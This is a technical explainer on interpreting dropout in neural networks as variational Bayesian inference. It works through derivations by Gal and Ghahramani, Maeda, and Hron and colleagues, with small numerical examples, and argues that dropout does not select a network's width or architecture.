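# Dropout as approximate Bayesian inference, and why it does not choose a network's width or architecture

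## Dropout, Bayesian inference and model choice: the background

Dropout is a method of training neural networks that leaves out a random part of the network at every step. A group at the University of Toronto introduced it in 2012 to stop large networks from overfitting, which means matching their training data closely while doing badly on new data. Since 2015 many researchers have also interpreted dropout as a form of Bayesian inference that takes little computation. Bayesian inference is the branch of statistics that describes unknown quantities by probability distributions. Bayesian statistics has its own method for comparing models of different sizes, but ordinary dropout does not determine how large a network should be.

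### Layers, weights and width

A neural network computes its output in layers of units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by weights, adds the results, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function, such as the rectifier, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) defines the width of a layer as its number of units. A layer of width K that follows a layer of width H has K × H weights, so doubling both widths quadruples the number of weights between them.

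Training changes the weights a little at a time, in whichever direction reduces the error on the training examples. It does not change the architecture. The designer chooses the number of layers, their widths and the connections between them before training starts.

### The dropout algorithm

Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, give the standard description. Each unit has a keep probability p, typically 0.5 to 0.8 in hidden layers (those between input and output) and about 0.8 for inputs such as image patches. Training then repeats four steps:

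1. For one training example, draw a dropout mask: a random one or zero for each unit, with chance p of a one.
2. Run the network on the example, multiplying each unit's output by its entry in the mask. A unit with a zero contributes nothing.
3. Compute the error and update the weights that took part. The deleted units' weights receive no update from this example.
4. Restore every unit and draw a fresh mask for the next example.

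In practice the updates from a small batch of examples go in together, but each example still has its own mask. At prediction time the usual procedure deletes nothing. It uses every unit and multiplies the outgoing weights by p, because a unit that was present only a fraction p of the time in training would otherwise send on too much. Many programs divide by p during training instead, which comes to the same thing. (The letter needs watching. Labach, Salehinejad and Valaee (2019), in *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use p for the drop rate, which is one minus the keep probability.)

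Suppose a layer has three units, which for some input contribute 2, 3 and −2 to the sum entering one rectifier unit in the next layer. With a keep probability of 0.5, there are eight possible masks, each with probability 1/8.

| Mask | Sum entering the next unit | Output after the rectifier |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 2 | 2 |
| 010 | 3 | 3 |
| 001 | −2 | 0 |
| 110 | 5 | 5 |
| 101 | 0 | 0 |
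| 011 | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | 3 | 3 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.75 |

The full layer with halved weights passes on a sum of (2 + 3 − 2)/2 = 1.5, which equals the average sum over the masks. After the rectifier, the rescaled network still gives 1.5, but the true average is 1.75. Weight rescaling is therefore an approximation when a non-linear function follows the mask. The masks are equally likely only when p = 0.5. At p = 0.8, the mask that keeps all three units has probability 0.512, and the one that deletes all three has probability 0.008.

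### Deleting weights instead of units

Wan, Zeiler and colleagues (2013), in *Regularization of Neural Networks using DropConnect*, applied the mask to individual weights instead of units. If three units feed two units in the next layer, there are six weights and so 64 possible masks. Ordinary dropout on the three units can produce only eight of these, because dropping a unit removes both of its outgoing weights.

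DropConnect also handles prediction differently. Wan and colleagues objected that averaging before the non-linear function has no mathematical justification, for the reason shown in the table. They approximated the randomly masked sum by a Gaussian with the same mean and variance, drew samples from it, passed each through the non-linear function and averaged the results. In the three-unit example, the Gaussian has mean 1.5 and variance 4.25, and the average after the rectifier is about 1.78. The exact average is 1.75, and simple rescaling gives 1.5.

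On MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, the rectifier networks with two layers of 800 units had a test error of 1.20% with DropConnect, 1.28% with dropout and 1.62% with neither method. With sigmoid units, whose output rises smoothly from zero to one, dropout had the lower error (1.38%, against 1.55% for DropConnect), so it is hard to call either method better in general.

### Origin, and the first explanation

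Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, gave two explanations of why randomly deleting units helps. The first is that it reduces co-adaptation, in which a unit can become useful only in combination with certain other units whose mistakes it corrects. Such combinations tend to fit the training set and fail on other data. With random deletion, each unit has to be useful in many combinations. On MNIST, the best published result for a plain network, without tricks such as distorted copies of the images, was 160 errors on 10,000 test digits. Deleting half the hidden units reduced this to about 130, and also deleting a fifth of the input pixels reduced it to about 110. Later in 2012, a network with dropout won the ImageNet image-recognition competition by a wide margin, although dropout was only one part of that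 system.

The other account treats dropout as model averaging. A network with N units that dropout can delete contains 2^N "thinned" networks, one for each mask, all sharing the same weights. Each training step trains one of them, and most are never sampled. The rescaled network used for prediction approximates the average of them all. For one hidden layer followed by a softmax (the function that turns scores into class probabilities), Hinton and colleagues noted that this is exact at p = 0.5 if the average is the geometric mean of the thinned networks' probabilities. The scores are linear in the hidden units' outputs, so averaging the scores over masks halves each unit's contribution. Deeper networks have no such guarantee, but Srivastava and colleagues checked the approximation on MNIST by sampling thinned networks and averaging their predictions. They needed about 50 samples to match the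 rescaled network, and further samples improved on it by less than one standard deviation.

Both Toronto papers distinguish dropout's averaging over many networks from Bayesian model averaging. A Bayesian average weights each network by how plausible it was beforehand and how well it fits the data. Dropout weights each thinned network by the probability of its mask, which the designer sets through p before seeing any data; at p = 0.5 all the weights are equal. The data do shape the parameters that the thinned networks share, but a thinned network that fits better does not get a larger share of the average.

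Srivastava and colleagues compared an ordinary network, a dropout network and a Bayesian neural network on predicting how cells splice RNA, using a small genetics data set of 2,932 training cases. The ordinary network scored 440 bits, the dropout network 567 and the Bayesian network 623, where higher is better. The Bayesian network had a few tens of hidden units, while the dropout network had thousands. Dropout made the extra width harmless or nearly harmless, but it did not determine how much width the problem needed.

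To choose an architecture for the 2012 speech and object-recognition experiments, the Toronto group trained many networks with different architectures and kept the one that did best on held-out validation data. The 2014 paper adds a rule of thumb that starts from a known best width: if n units are best for a layer in an ordinary network, the layer should have at least n/p units with dropout. At p = 0.5, a layer of 800 units becomes one of at least 1,600.

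### Prior, posterior and evidence

Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the unknown quantities before seeing the data. For a neural network the unknowns are the weights, w. The posterior is the distribution over the same weights after seeing the data, D, and Bayes' rule connects the two:

Pr(w | D) = Pr(D | w) × Pr(w) / Pr(D)

The likelihood, Pr(D | w), is the probability of the data under one setting of the weights. The denominator, Pr(D), is the likelihood averaged over the prior, and is called the marginal likelihood or evidence. Within a single model it is a constant that normalizes the posterior, but it also serves as the score for comparing models. MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, therefore separates two levels of inference, inferring the parameters of a given model and comparing models by their evidence.

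Suppose we compare two models of a coin after recording a particular sequence of ten tosses, five of them heads. The first model fixes the chance of heads at 1/2, so the sequence has probability (1/2)^10 = 1/1024. The second, more flexible model lets the chance of heads, θ, be anything from 0 to 1, with a uniform prior. Its evidence is the average of θ^5(1 − θ)^5 over that range, which is 1/2772. The flexible model includes the fair coin as a special case, so its best fit is just as good. But it also puts prior probability on heavily biased coins that predict this sequence badly, which lowers the average. If the two models were equally probable beforehand, the fair-coin model is now about 2.7 times as probable as the flexible one.

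The evidence penalizes only flexibility that the data do not require. If the sequence had contained nine heads, the evidence would still be 1/1024 for the fair coin but 1/110 for the flexible model, favoring the flexible model by a factor of about nine. As MacKay stresses, the penalty depends on how widely the prior spreads as well as on the number of parameters. A model with a uniform prior on θ between 0.4 and 0.6 has one free parameter, like the flexible model, but its evidence for the five-heads sequence is about 1/1090, close to the fair coin's 1/1024. The evidence for a given network width therefore depends on the prior over the weights at that width.

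### Variational inference and the ELBO

The coin's evidence takes one easy integral. A network's evidence takes an integral over every weight at once, often millions of them, and nobody can do it exactly. Variational inference replaces the integral with an optimisation. One picks a family of manageable distributions and searches it for the member q, the approximating distribution, that lies closest to the posterior. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

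KL(q ‖ posterior) = average under q of [log q(w) − log Pr(w | D)]

The Kullback-Leibler divergence between q and the posterior is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. It is not symmetric, so exchanging q and the posterior generally gives a different number.

This formula contains the posterior, which is the thing nobody can compute. Substituting Bayes' rule for Pr(w | D) isolates the difficulty in one constant, log Pr(D), and rearranging gives the identity on which the whole subject turns:

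log evidence = ELBO(q) + KL(q ‖ posterior)

where

ELBO(q) = average under q of log Pr(D | w) − KL(q ‖ prior)

The evidence lower bound (ELBO) cannot exceed the log evidence, because a KL divergence cannot be negative. Its first term is higher when q favors weights that explain the data, and its second term lowers the ELBO as q moves away from the prior. Both terms can be computed. For a fixed model, the log evidence on the left-hand side of the identity does not depend on q, so raising the ELBO lowers the divergence between q and the posterior by the same amount.

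We can check this with the flexible coin model, whose log evidence for five heads in ten tosses is −7.93 (natural log). The three rows below use different choices of q, from the prior to the exact posterior.

| Approximating distribution q(θ) | Average log likelihood | KL to prior | ELBO | KL to posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (the prior) | −10.00 | 0 | −10.00 | 2.07 |
| 30 θ^2(1 − θ)^2 | −7.83 | 0.27 | −8.10 | 0.17 |
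| 2772 θ^5(1 − θ)^5 (the posterior) | −7.37 | 0.56 | −7.93 | 0 |

The last two columns add up to −7.93 in every row. With a network, we see only the ELBO, so we can't tell directly how far it still falls below the log evidence.

### Three questions about dropout

In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) argued that training a network with dropout before every weight layer is mathematically equivalent to variational inference in a known Bayesian model, with the random masks supplying the randomness in the approximate posterior q. They concluded that one could leave dropout on at prediction time and estimate the network's uncertainty from the spread of its predictions, a practice now known as MC dropout. Discussions of this result often conflate three questions that can have different answers.

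Dropout is variational inference in form if its training objective is the negative of an ELBO, up to constants, for some prior and some family of approximating distributions. This can be settled by derivation, but a positive answer implies fairly little. In the coin problem, allowing only the uniform distribution would also be variational inference, even though the result would be useless.

How well dropout approximates the posterior depends on the size of KL(q ‖ posterior) for the best q that the masks can produce, and on which features of the posterior that q gets wrong. Successful optimisation finds the best q in this family, but even that q may be a poor approximation. *Variational Inference* (Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe, 2016) reports that the method usually understates the posterior's variance because of the direction in which it measures divergence. This is a concern for MC dropout,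 which people use to estimate that variance.

Dropout does not choose a network's width. The Bayesian score for width K is log Pr(D | K), which requires a separate integral for each K. Training one network at one width treats this score as a constant and does not require its value. One could instead compare the ELBOs of several networks. Blei and colleagues say that this sometimes works in practice but has no theoretical justification, because the gap between the ELBO and the log evidence can differ from model to model. In the example of the coin with nine heads, the log evidence is −4.70 for the flexible model and −6.93 for the fair coin, so the flexible model should rank first. But with q held at the uniform distribution, the flexible model's ELBO is −10, so ranking by ELBO puts the fair coin first.

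## How training with random deletion was derived as variational inference

Showing that dropout has the form of variational inference requires a prior, a likelihood and a family of approximating distributions that together give an ELBO that leads to the dropout loss. Gal and Ghahramani supplied these for a network with one hidden layer. Their derivation has five steps, only some of which are exact.

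They began with regression, where the output is a number. The loss they wanted to recover is the one people already used with dropout:

dropout loss = (1/2N) Σ (y_n − ŷ_n)² + λ × (sum of all squared weights and biases)

Here N is the number of training examples, y_n is the observed output for example n, and ŷ_n is the network's output under a random mask. A bias is a constant that a unit adds to its weighted sum. The second part of the loss is weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, and the designer sets its strength λ.

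### From a Gaussian process to hidden units

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. Its covariance function C(x, x′) fixes how closely the function's values at two inputs x and x′ vary together. Gal and Ghahramani chose the covariance

C(x, x′) = average over w and b of h(w·x + b) × h(w·x′ + b)

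where h is a non-linear function such as the rectifier, w is a vector of standard Gaussian numbers, and b is a random bias. This average is an integral, which they approximated with K random draws:

Ĉ(x, x′) = (1/K) Σ_k h(w_k·x + b_k) × h(w_k·x′ + b_k)

Each draw contributes one random feature, h(w_k·x + b_k). That is also the formula for the output of a hidden unit with incoming weights w_k and bias b_k. Now consider the function

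f(x) = √(1/K) Σ_k v_k h(w_k·x + b_k)

in which every v_k is an independent standard Gaussian number. When we average f(x) × f(x′) over the v's, the terms that pair two different units vanish, and what remains is exactly Ĉ(x, x′). So a Gaussian process with covariance Ĉ is the same thing as a network with one hidden layer of width K and random outgoing weights v_k. The observed output is f(x) plus Gaussian noise with variance 1/τ, where τ is the precision of the noise.

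Replacing C with Ĉ is an approximation that improves as K grows, while rewriting the result as a network is exact. Gal and Ghahramani then treat the w's, b's and v's as unknowns with a prior and a posterior, so the posterior they approximate is over the parameters of a finite network of width K. The width entered the derivation as the number of draws in a sum. It has no prior, and no later step updates it.

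### A mixture of two narrow Gaussians

The weights form two matrices. W1 has a row for each input and a column for each hidden unit, and W2 has a row for each hidden unit and a column for each output. Each row holds all the outgoing weights of one unit, so setting it to zero deletes that unit.

In the second step, Gal and Ghahramani let the approximating distribution for each row be

q(row) = p × Gaussian(m, s²) + (1 − p) × Gaussian(0, s²)

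where m is a vector that training will adjust, s is a small standard deviation, and p is the keep probability, which the designer fixes in advance. With probability p the row lies very close to m, and otherwise it lies very close to zero. Different rows are independent. Each bias gets a single narrow Gaussian around a learned value, so no bias ever drops out.

The algebra is exact for this choice of q, but the choice limits how good the best approximation can be. If a row has m = (2, 1) and p = 0.5, its two weights are either (2, 1) or (0, 0), ignoring the tiny s. Their means are 1 and 0.5, their variances are 1 and 0.25, and their correlation is 1. In general, a weight with learned value m has mean pm and variance p(1 − p)m², so with p fixed, training can change its variance only by changing m.

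This q is attractive because it adds no parameters. The mixture needs only the m's, which are the weights an ordinary dropout network already has. A more conventional Gaussian q needs a mean and a variance for each weight, which doubles the number of parameters.

### One mask per training example

The first term of the ELBO is the average log likelihood under q. With Gaussian noise, example n contributes −(τ/2)(y_n − ŷ_n)², plus a constant that depends only on τ. The average over q includes every combination of kept and deleted rows, and there are too many combinations to sum.

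Gal and Ghahramani estimated it by sampling. They wrote each random row as

row = z × m + s × ε

where z is one with probability p and zero otherwise, and ε is standard Gaussian noise. The z's together make up a dropout mask. For each example they drew one mask, ran the network, and used the resulting squared error in place of the average. Because the randomness sits in z and ε, the usual training procedure can compute the derivative with respect to m. When z is zero, that derivative is zero as well, so the outgoing weights of a deleted unit receive no update, just as in the dropout algorithm.

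Each example can have its own mask, even though the Bayesian model has one set of weights for the whole data set, because the log likelihood is a sum over examples, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. This third step is therefore exact in expectation. A single shared mask would be too, but usually with more noise. Each update is noisy, but if the step size shrinks at a suitable rate, training reaches the same limit as it would with the exact average. For a neural network, that limit is generally a local optimum.

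### The KL term becomes weight decay

The fourth step deals with KL(q ‖ prior), assuming a Gaussian prior on each weight with mean zero and variance 1/l². Gal and Ghahramani call l the prior length-scale. A larger l favors smaller weights, and so functions that change more slowly with the input.

The KL divergence has two parts. The average log prior is easy to compute exactly. The entropy of q, a measure of how spread out it is, has no closed formula for a mixture of two Gaussians. If the two Gaussians barely overlap, however, the entropy is close to that of a single Gaussian plus the entropy of the coin toss that picks between them, H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). For a row with d weights this gives

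KL(q ‖ prior) ≈ (p l²/2) ‖m‖² + (d/2)(l²s² − log s² − log l² − 1) − H(p)

where ‖m‖² is the sum of the squared entries of m. (One line in the body of Gal and Ghahramani's appendix leaves out the factor of one half in the second term, but the proposition they prove includes it.)

Their argument for ignoring the overlap assumes that K is large and that the learned vectors look like random Gaussian draws, which lie far apart in many dimensions. The argument applies to the rows of W1, which have K entries. But a row of W2 has one entry per output, often just one, however wide the hidden layer is, so only a small s can keep its two Gaussians apart. In practice this matters little. Overlap can lower the entropy by at most H(p), so the formula understates the KL of a row by at most log 2, or about 0.69. With a small s, the error affects training only for rows whose m is almost zero.

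Only the first of the three terms contains m. It penalizes squared weights, which is weight decay. Gal and Ghahramani omit the other two as constants. This is valid within one training run, but both terms depend on the layer's width.

### The final objective

In the last step, Gal and Ghahramani made s so small that a computer rounds the noise to zero. Each row is then either m or zero, and ŷ_n is the output of an ordinary dropout network. They did not set s to exactly zero, because the term −log s² would become infinite.

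Changing the sign of the ELBO and dividing by τN, which does not move the optimum, gives the objective that training minimises:

(1/2N) Σ (y_n − ŷ_n)² + Σ_i [ (p_i l² / 2τN) ‖M_i‖² + (l² / 2τN) ‖b_i‖² ]

The second sum runs over the layers. M_i is the matrix whose rows are the learned vectors m for layer i, p_i is the keep probability for those rows, and b_i holds the learned biases. Comparing this with the dropout loss gives λ = p l² / (2Nτ), or

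τ = p l² / (2Nλ)

This identity links the weight decay λ, which the designer sets, to the noise precision τ in the Bayesian model. Suppose there are 500 training examples, the keep probability is 0.95, the length-scale is 0.01 and λ is 10⁻⁶. Then τ = 0.95 × 0.0001 / (2 × 500 × 0.000001) = 0.095. The noise variance is 1/0.095, or about 10.5, so the noise has a standard deviation of about 3.2 in the units of the output. The table shows the effect of changing one setting at a time.

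| Setting changed | τ | Noise standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.095 | 3.24 |
| l = 0.02 | 0.38 | 1.62 |
| λ = 10⁻⁵ | 0.0095 | 10.3 |
| N = 1,000 | 0.0475 | 4.59 |
| p = 0.5 | 0.05 | 4.47 |

In the row for l = 0.02, doubling l with λ fixed halves the standard deviation of the noise that the Bayesian model assumes in the data. The trained network stays the same, because the training loss contains λ but neither l nor τ. A given λ fixes only the ratio l²/τ, so the individual values have to be set another way. In their regression experiments, Gal and Ghahramani set l to 0.01 for most data sets, based on the range of the data. They then searched for the τ that gave the best predictions on held-out data and used the identity to set λ.

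The identity depends on the exact form of the loss. Many programs minimise the mean squared error without the factor of one half, which removes the 2 from the identity. The usual dropout loss also applies the same λ to all weights and biases, whereas the derived objective scales the decay by p for weights but not for biases. A single λ is consistent with the theory only if each layer, and the biases, have their own length-scale.

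The network's output also has a factor of √(1/K) that ordinary networks do not have. Gal and Ghahramani showed that one can absorb it into the outgoing weights, which then have prior variance 1/K. The weight decay on these weights becomes K p / (2τN), so a hidden layer of 50 units needs 50 times as much decay on its outgoing weights as it would with unit prior variance.

For classification, the softmax loss replaces the squared error and τ is 1, so λ = p l² / (2N). With 60,000 training images, a keep probability of 0.5 and λ = 0.0005, l² is 120, which implies a prior standard deviation of about 0.09 for each weight.

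Gal and Ghahramani stress that they make no simplifying assumptions about how people use dropout. That seems fair of the random deletions, which match the practice exactly. The approximations are on the Bayesian side, in the finite sum for the covariance, the entropy of the mixture and the treatment of s.

### The mean and variance of MC dropout

Once q stands in for the posterior, a prediction for a new input x* averages over q. Each draw of the weights predicts a Gaussian with mean ŷ and variance 1/τ, so the full prediction is a mixture of such Gaussians, one for each mask. Its mean is the average of ŷ over masks, which T random passes through the network estimate as

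mean ≈ (1/T) Σ_t ŷ_t

For the variance, note that under one draw of the weights the average of the squared output is 1/τ + ŷ². Averaging this over masks and subtracting the square of the mean gives

variance ≈ 1/τ + (1/T) Σ_t ŷ_t² − (mean)²

The first term is noise that would remain even if we knew the right weights. The rest is the spread between passes, which is supposed to represent epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about which function is right.

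We can apply this to the three-unit example from the previous section by treating the rectifier's output as the prediction. Over the eight masks, the outputs have a mean of 1.75 and their squares have a mean of 6, so the variance of the outputs is 6 − 1.75² = 2.94. If τ is 0.5, the noise adds 2, for a total variance of 4.94 and a standard deviation of 2.2.

Both formulas are exact for the given q as T grows. With few passes, the spread comes out slightly too small, by 10% on average at T = 10, because the formula divides by T instead of T − 1. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw their plots and found that ten gave a reasonable estimate. They also warn that the mixture probably has many separate peaks, so its mean and variance give only a glimpse of its shape. To score a prediction against an observed value y*, they used the whole mixture:

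log predictive density ≈ log [ (1/T) Σ_t Gaussian density of y* with mean ŷ_t and variance 1/τ ]

This score falls if τ is too large, because the model then assigns very low probability to its errors, and also if τ is too small, because the predictions are then needlessly vague. Held-out data can therefore determine τ, unlike the training loss.

For classification, one averages the class probabilities from the random passes.

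### Leaving out the Gaussian process

The derivation can also start from a Bayesian neural network instead of a Gaussian process. In *Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks with Bernoulli Approximate Variational Inference*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) put a Gaussian prior on each weight matrix, used the same kind of masked matrix for q, and estimated the likelihood term with one mask per example. This version skips the first step of the earlier derivation and its error, but keeps the earlier approximations in the KL term.

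*Counterfactual Prediction with Deep Instrumental Variables Networks* (2016), a paper on estimating causal effects, also derives dropout training as variational inference and states that "there is no need to introduce the GP construction". *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) applies the direct derivation to networks that process a sequence one step at a time. These networks use the same weight matrices at every step, so one draw from q deletes the same rows throughout the sequence.

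The Gaussian process shows what an architecture assumes. Gal and Ghahramani's *On Modern Deep Learning and Variational Inference* compares two ways to combine inputs x and y. If one hidden layer receives both inputs, the corresponding covariance between two cases is high when they agree on both x and y. If x and y have separate hidden layers whose outputs are added, the covariance is a sum of one part for x and one for y. A designer who knows which assumption suits the data can choose between these architectures, but the dropout objective does not compare them.

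### Deeper networks, single weights and convolutions

For two hidden layers, Gal and Ghahramani fed the output of one Gaussian process into the covariance function of the next. They had to change the second covariance function, because using the first one twice would put a product of two Gaussian matrices between the layers, and that product has a complicated distribution. In the new function, only the biases are random, and they approximated the function's integral with a single draw of the bias vector. In the direct version, which avoids this complication, every weight matrix has its own prior and its own q, and the KL terms add up over the layers.

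The result applies to networks with dropout before every weight layer. Many networks use it only before some layers, which amounts to setting the keep probability p to 1 for the others. The approximating distribution for the weights in those other layers shrinks to a single point, so the network combines approximate Bayesian inference in some layers with point estimates in the rest.

DropConnect, which deletes individual weights, needs only a different q, with a separate z for each weight instead of one for each row. The weight decay is the same, because the squares of the individual entries have the same sum. But weights in the same row are no longer correlated, so the two weights in the earlier example with m = (2, 1) would be independent. Each mixture now covers a single number, so the argument from high dimensions no longer applies, and the approximation of the KL term relies entirely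 on s being small. Gaussian dropout corresponds to another q, in which Gaussian noise with mean 1 multiplies the learned weights.

Convolutional networks take a little more work. A convolutional layer slides small filters, or kernels, across an image. Gal and Ghahramani rewrote this as a product of two matrices, with each overlapping patch of the image as a row of the first and each kernel as a column of the second. For example, a 28 × 28 image has 576 patches of size 5 × 5, so a layer with 20 kernels multiplies a 576 × 25 matrix by a 25 × 20 matrix and produces 11,520 numbers, one for each pair of a patch and a kernel. The dropout version draws a separate zero or one for each of these numbers. This can be implemented by applying ordinary dropout to the layer's output before pooling, the operation that merges neighboring outputs.

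Dropout in a convolutional network can delete a kernel for one patch and keep it for the next. This does not quite fit the Bayesian interpretation, because the network uses the same kernel for all patches, so a single draw of the weights should delete it everywhere or nowhere. Gal and Ghahramani account for this by giving each kernel–patch pair its own random variable, with the same learned mean for all patches. Strictly, the approximating distribution q therefore describes a model with a separate copy of the kernel for every patch.

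Gal and Ghahramani trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, with dropout after every layer, on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small color photographs. When they tested it with rescaled weights, the error was very high, which may explain why people had avoided dropout after convolutions. When they instead averaged 50 random passes through the same trained network, the error was the lowest of all the variants they compared. They suspected that weight rescaling is inaccurate here because pooling is non-linear.

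Averaging 100 passes helped less on three published CIFAR-10 networks that had not been designed this way, reducing the error from 10.43% to 10.27%, from 9.37% to 9.32% and from 7.95% to 7.71%. Gal and Ghahramani saw no improvement on the much larger ImageNet data set. With only 1,875 MNIST images, even the network with dropout everywhere overfitted, which they attributed to the weakness of the approximating distribution.

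### Maeda's earlier reading

Maeda (2014), in *A Bayesian Encourages Dropout*, had already given dropout a Bayesian interpretation, with the roles arranged differently. The unknown quantity is the mask, z, and the weights, θ, are hyperparameters, meaning settings that one tunes instead of inferring a distribution for them. Each mask picks out a smaller network, so a posterior over masks would be a posterior over networks with different inputs and hidden units. The evidence for a setting of the weights is the likelihood averaged over the prior on masks, and its lower bound is

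log Pr(D | θ) ≥ average under q(z) of log Pr(D | z, θ) − KL(q(z) ‖ prior on z)

If q(z) equals the prior on masks, the KL term is zero and the objective reduces to the average log likelihood under random masks. Maximising this over θ is dropout training without weight decay. The derivation is exact and does not require wide layers or shrinking Gaussians. However, the data do not change the distribution over masks, and the derivation gives no posterior over the weights.

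Maeda distinguishes this model, in which a single unknown mask applies to the whole data set, from an earlier interpretation by Wang and Manning, in which every training example has its own hidden mask. When q equals the prior, both models have the same lower bound, so one cannot tell from the standard dropout objective which model is intended.

The difference matters once q can change. Maeda proposed learning the mask probabilities along with the weights, since a q closer to the posterior gives a tighter bound. He tested this on an artificial problem with a yes-or-no label and 1,000 input features, only 100 of which helped predict the label. Each informative feature had a mean of 0.1 for one label and −0.1 for the other, with a variance of 1. The best possible accuracy is about 84%. Maeda trained a linear classifier on 2,000 examples in four ways: without dropout, with a fixed drop rate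 of 0.5, with one learned rate for all features, and with a learned rate for each feature.

The single learned rate fell to zero, which gave almost the same accuracy as no dropout. The fixed rate of 0.5 was only slightly better. Learning a separate rate for each feature raised accuracy close to the theoretical limit, and the learned drop rates were low only for the 100 informative features. The classifier had no hidden units, so the experiment tested input selection but not the choice of width.

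## Whether the derivation is sound

The claim that dropout training is variational inference rests on four premises:

1. Each dropout mask is a draw from q, so training on random masks maximises the average log likelihood under q.
2. The prior and the data together define a proper posterior, meaning one whose total probability is 1.
3. The KL divergence from q to the prior exists and is finite.
4. As a function of the learned weights m, that divergence is weight decay plus a constant.

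If all four hold, the training objective is a lower bound on the log evidence, and improving it moves q closer to the posterior.

Dropout masks match draws from q exactly, except in the awkward case of convolutional layers. A Gaussian prior also gives a proper posterior. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, proved that the log-uniform prior, which some researchers use with Gaussian dropout, generally does not. Their objection to ordinary dropout concerns the KL divergence. Ghahramani co-wrote the original derivation, so he is partly correcting his own work.

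### One weight and two points

Suppose a network has a single weight with a standard Gaussian prior, a keep probability of 0.5, and m = 2. Under dropout, the weight is exactly 2 half the time and 0 the other half. The prior gives the interval from 1.99 to 2.01 a probability of about 0.001 and the interval from 1.9999 to 2.0001 about 0.00001. It gives the value 2 itself a probability of zero, as it does any single number. But q gives all three a probability of 0.5.

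The KL divergence from q to the prior averages the log of the ratio between the two distributions. Here that ratio is 0.5/0, so the divergence is not finite. The divergence from q to the posterior is not finite either, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, which makes the posterior zero wherever the prior is zero.

The general condition is absolute continuity, which means that any set of weights with probability zero under the prior must also have probability zero under q. Hron and colleagues call the divergence undefined when this condition fails. Some textbooks set it to infinity instead, but this does not fix the argument. The divergence would be infinite for m = 1, m = 2 and m = 200 alike, so it could not favour one value of m over another during training.

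The objection applies in full to the direct derivation, in which Gal and Ghahramani define q as a learned matrix multiplied by zeros and ones. It also applies to a form of Gaussian dropout that multiplies a whole row of weights by one random number. If the row is (2, 1), every draw lies on the line through (0, 0) and (2, 1), and a Gaussian prior on the plane gives that line probability zero. Separate Gaussian noise on each weight avoids the problem, because the draws then spread over the whole plane.

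### Adding noise or using a grid

One repair is to add a small amount of noise, s, to each point, as Gal and Ghahramani did. The divergence is then finite for any s above zero, but dropout itself has s = 0.

Gal (2016) changed the prior instead, in the "Deep Insights" chapter of the doctoral thesis *Uncertainty in Deep Learning*. The new prior covers a finite grid of values, such as the numbers a computer can represent, and gives each value a probability proportional to the Gaussian density there. A weight of exactly 2 then has a positive prior probability, about 0.054 times the grid spacing, so q needs no added noise.

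The table gives the KL divergence to the prior in the one-weight example, with the same number used as either the grid spacing or the noise s.

| Spacing or noise | Grid, m = 1 | Grid, m = 2 | Noise, m = 1 | Noise, m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.78 | 3.53 | 1.36 | 2.11 |
| 0.001 | 7.38 | 8.13 | 5.96 | 6.71 |
| 0.000001 | 14.29 | 15.04 | 12.87 | 13.62 |

All four columns grow without limit down the table. However, the value for m = 2 is 0.75 higher than the value for m = 1 with either repair and at every scale. Weight decay gives the same difference, since p(2² − 1²)/2 = 0.75 when p = 0.5. Training depends only on how the values differ between choices of m, so the part that diverges does not affect it.

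Gal argued that the grid gives a tighter bound because its formula has no term in s. But the formula does have a term in the grid spacing, and that term grows in the same way when the grid becomes finer. The grid's advantage is that a computer's number format fixes the spacing, whereas s is arbitrary.

Neither repair came with a fully satisfactory proof. The thesis appendix *KL condition* requires only that the KL divergence and the weight decay have the same gradient with respect to the learned weights. For the noise repair, it keeps the earlier assumption that the learned rows look like random Gaussian draws. Hron and colleagues objected that training determines those rows, and that networks usually start with rows scaled to about the same length, regardless of how many entries they have. The distance between the two Gaussians therefore need not grow with the dimension, although the proof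 requires it to. This criticism of the proof is fair, but the result still holds because a small s also keeps the Gaussians apart.

Using a grid leaves a different gap, because training moves weights continuously rather than between grid points. Gal proposed to "relax the objective" and optimise in a continuous space, but gave no details. Hron and colleagues point out that defining the relaxation as whatever satisfies the KL condition would risk making the argument circular.

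### The common limit of the two repairs

Hron and colleagues closed these gaps with a theorem. Suppose that the prior has a continuous density and that q puts its probability on a finite set of points with rational coordinates. (All the numbers a computer stores are rational.) Add Gaussian noise to q and let it shrink, or put both distributions on an ever finer grid with equal cells. In either case, subtract from the KL divergence a suitable constant that depends on the scale of the noise or grid but not on q or the prior. Both results converge to the same limit:

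average under q of [log q(w) − log prior density at w]

where q(w) is the probability of the point w. For D weights with noise of standard deviation s, the constant is −(D/2) log(2πe s²). In the one-weight example with m = 2 and s = 0.001, it equals 5.49, and 6.71 − 5.49 is about 1.23, with rounding. For a grid with spacing 0.001, the constant is 6.91, and 8.13 − 6.91 again gives about 1.23.

The constant does not depend on q, so it does not change as training moves the points around and can be dropped during a training run. In general, though, the best q for each noise level need not converge to the best q for the limit. Hron and colleagues note that this does not affect ordinary dropout, because Gal and Ghahramani's training objective already has the same gradients as the limit.

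A second theorem extends the noise repair to distributions that lie on a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat surface, including Gaussian dropout with one random number per row. The constant then also depends on the surface's dimension. With a grid, it would depend on the surface's direction as well, so the two repairs no longer agree as closely.

### What the quasi-KL divergence rewards

Hron and colleagues call the limit the quasi-KL divergence. It looks like the ordinary formula, but it compares a probability with a density. For a target distribution P and the set S of points that q can produce, they rewrite it as

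quasi-KL(q ‖ P) = KL(q ‖ P restricted to S) − log Z_S

where Z_S is the sum of P's density over the points in S. "P restricted to S" means these densities divided by Z_S, so that they add up to 1.

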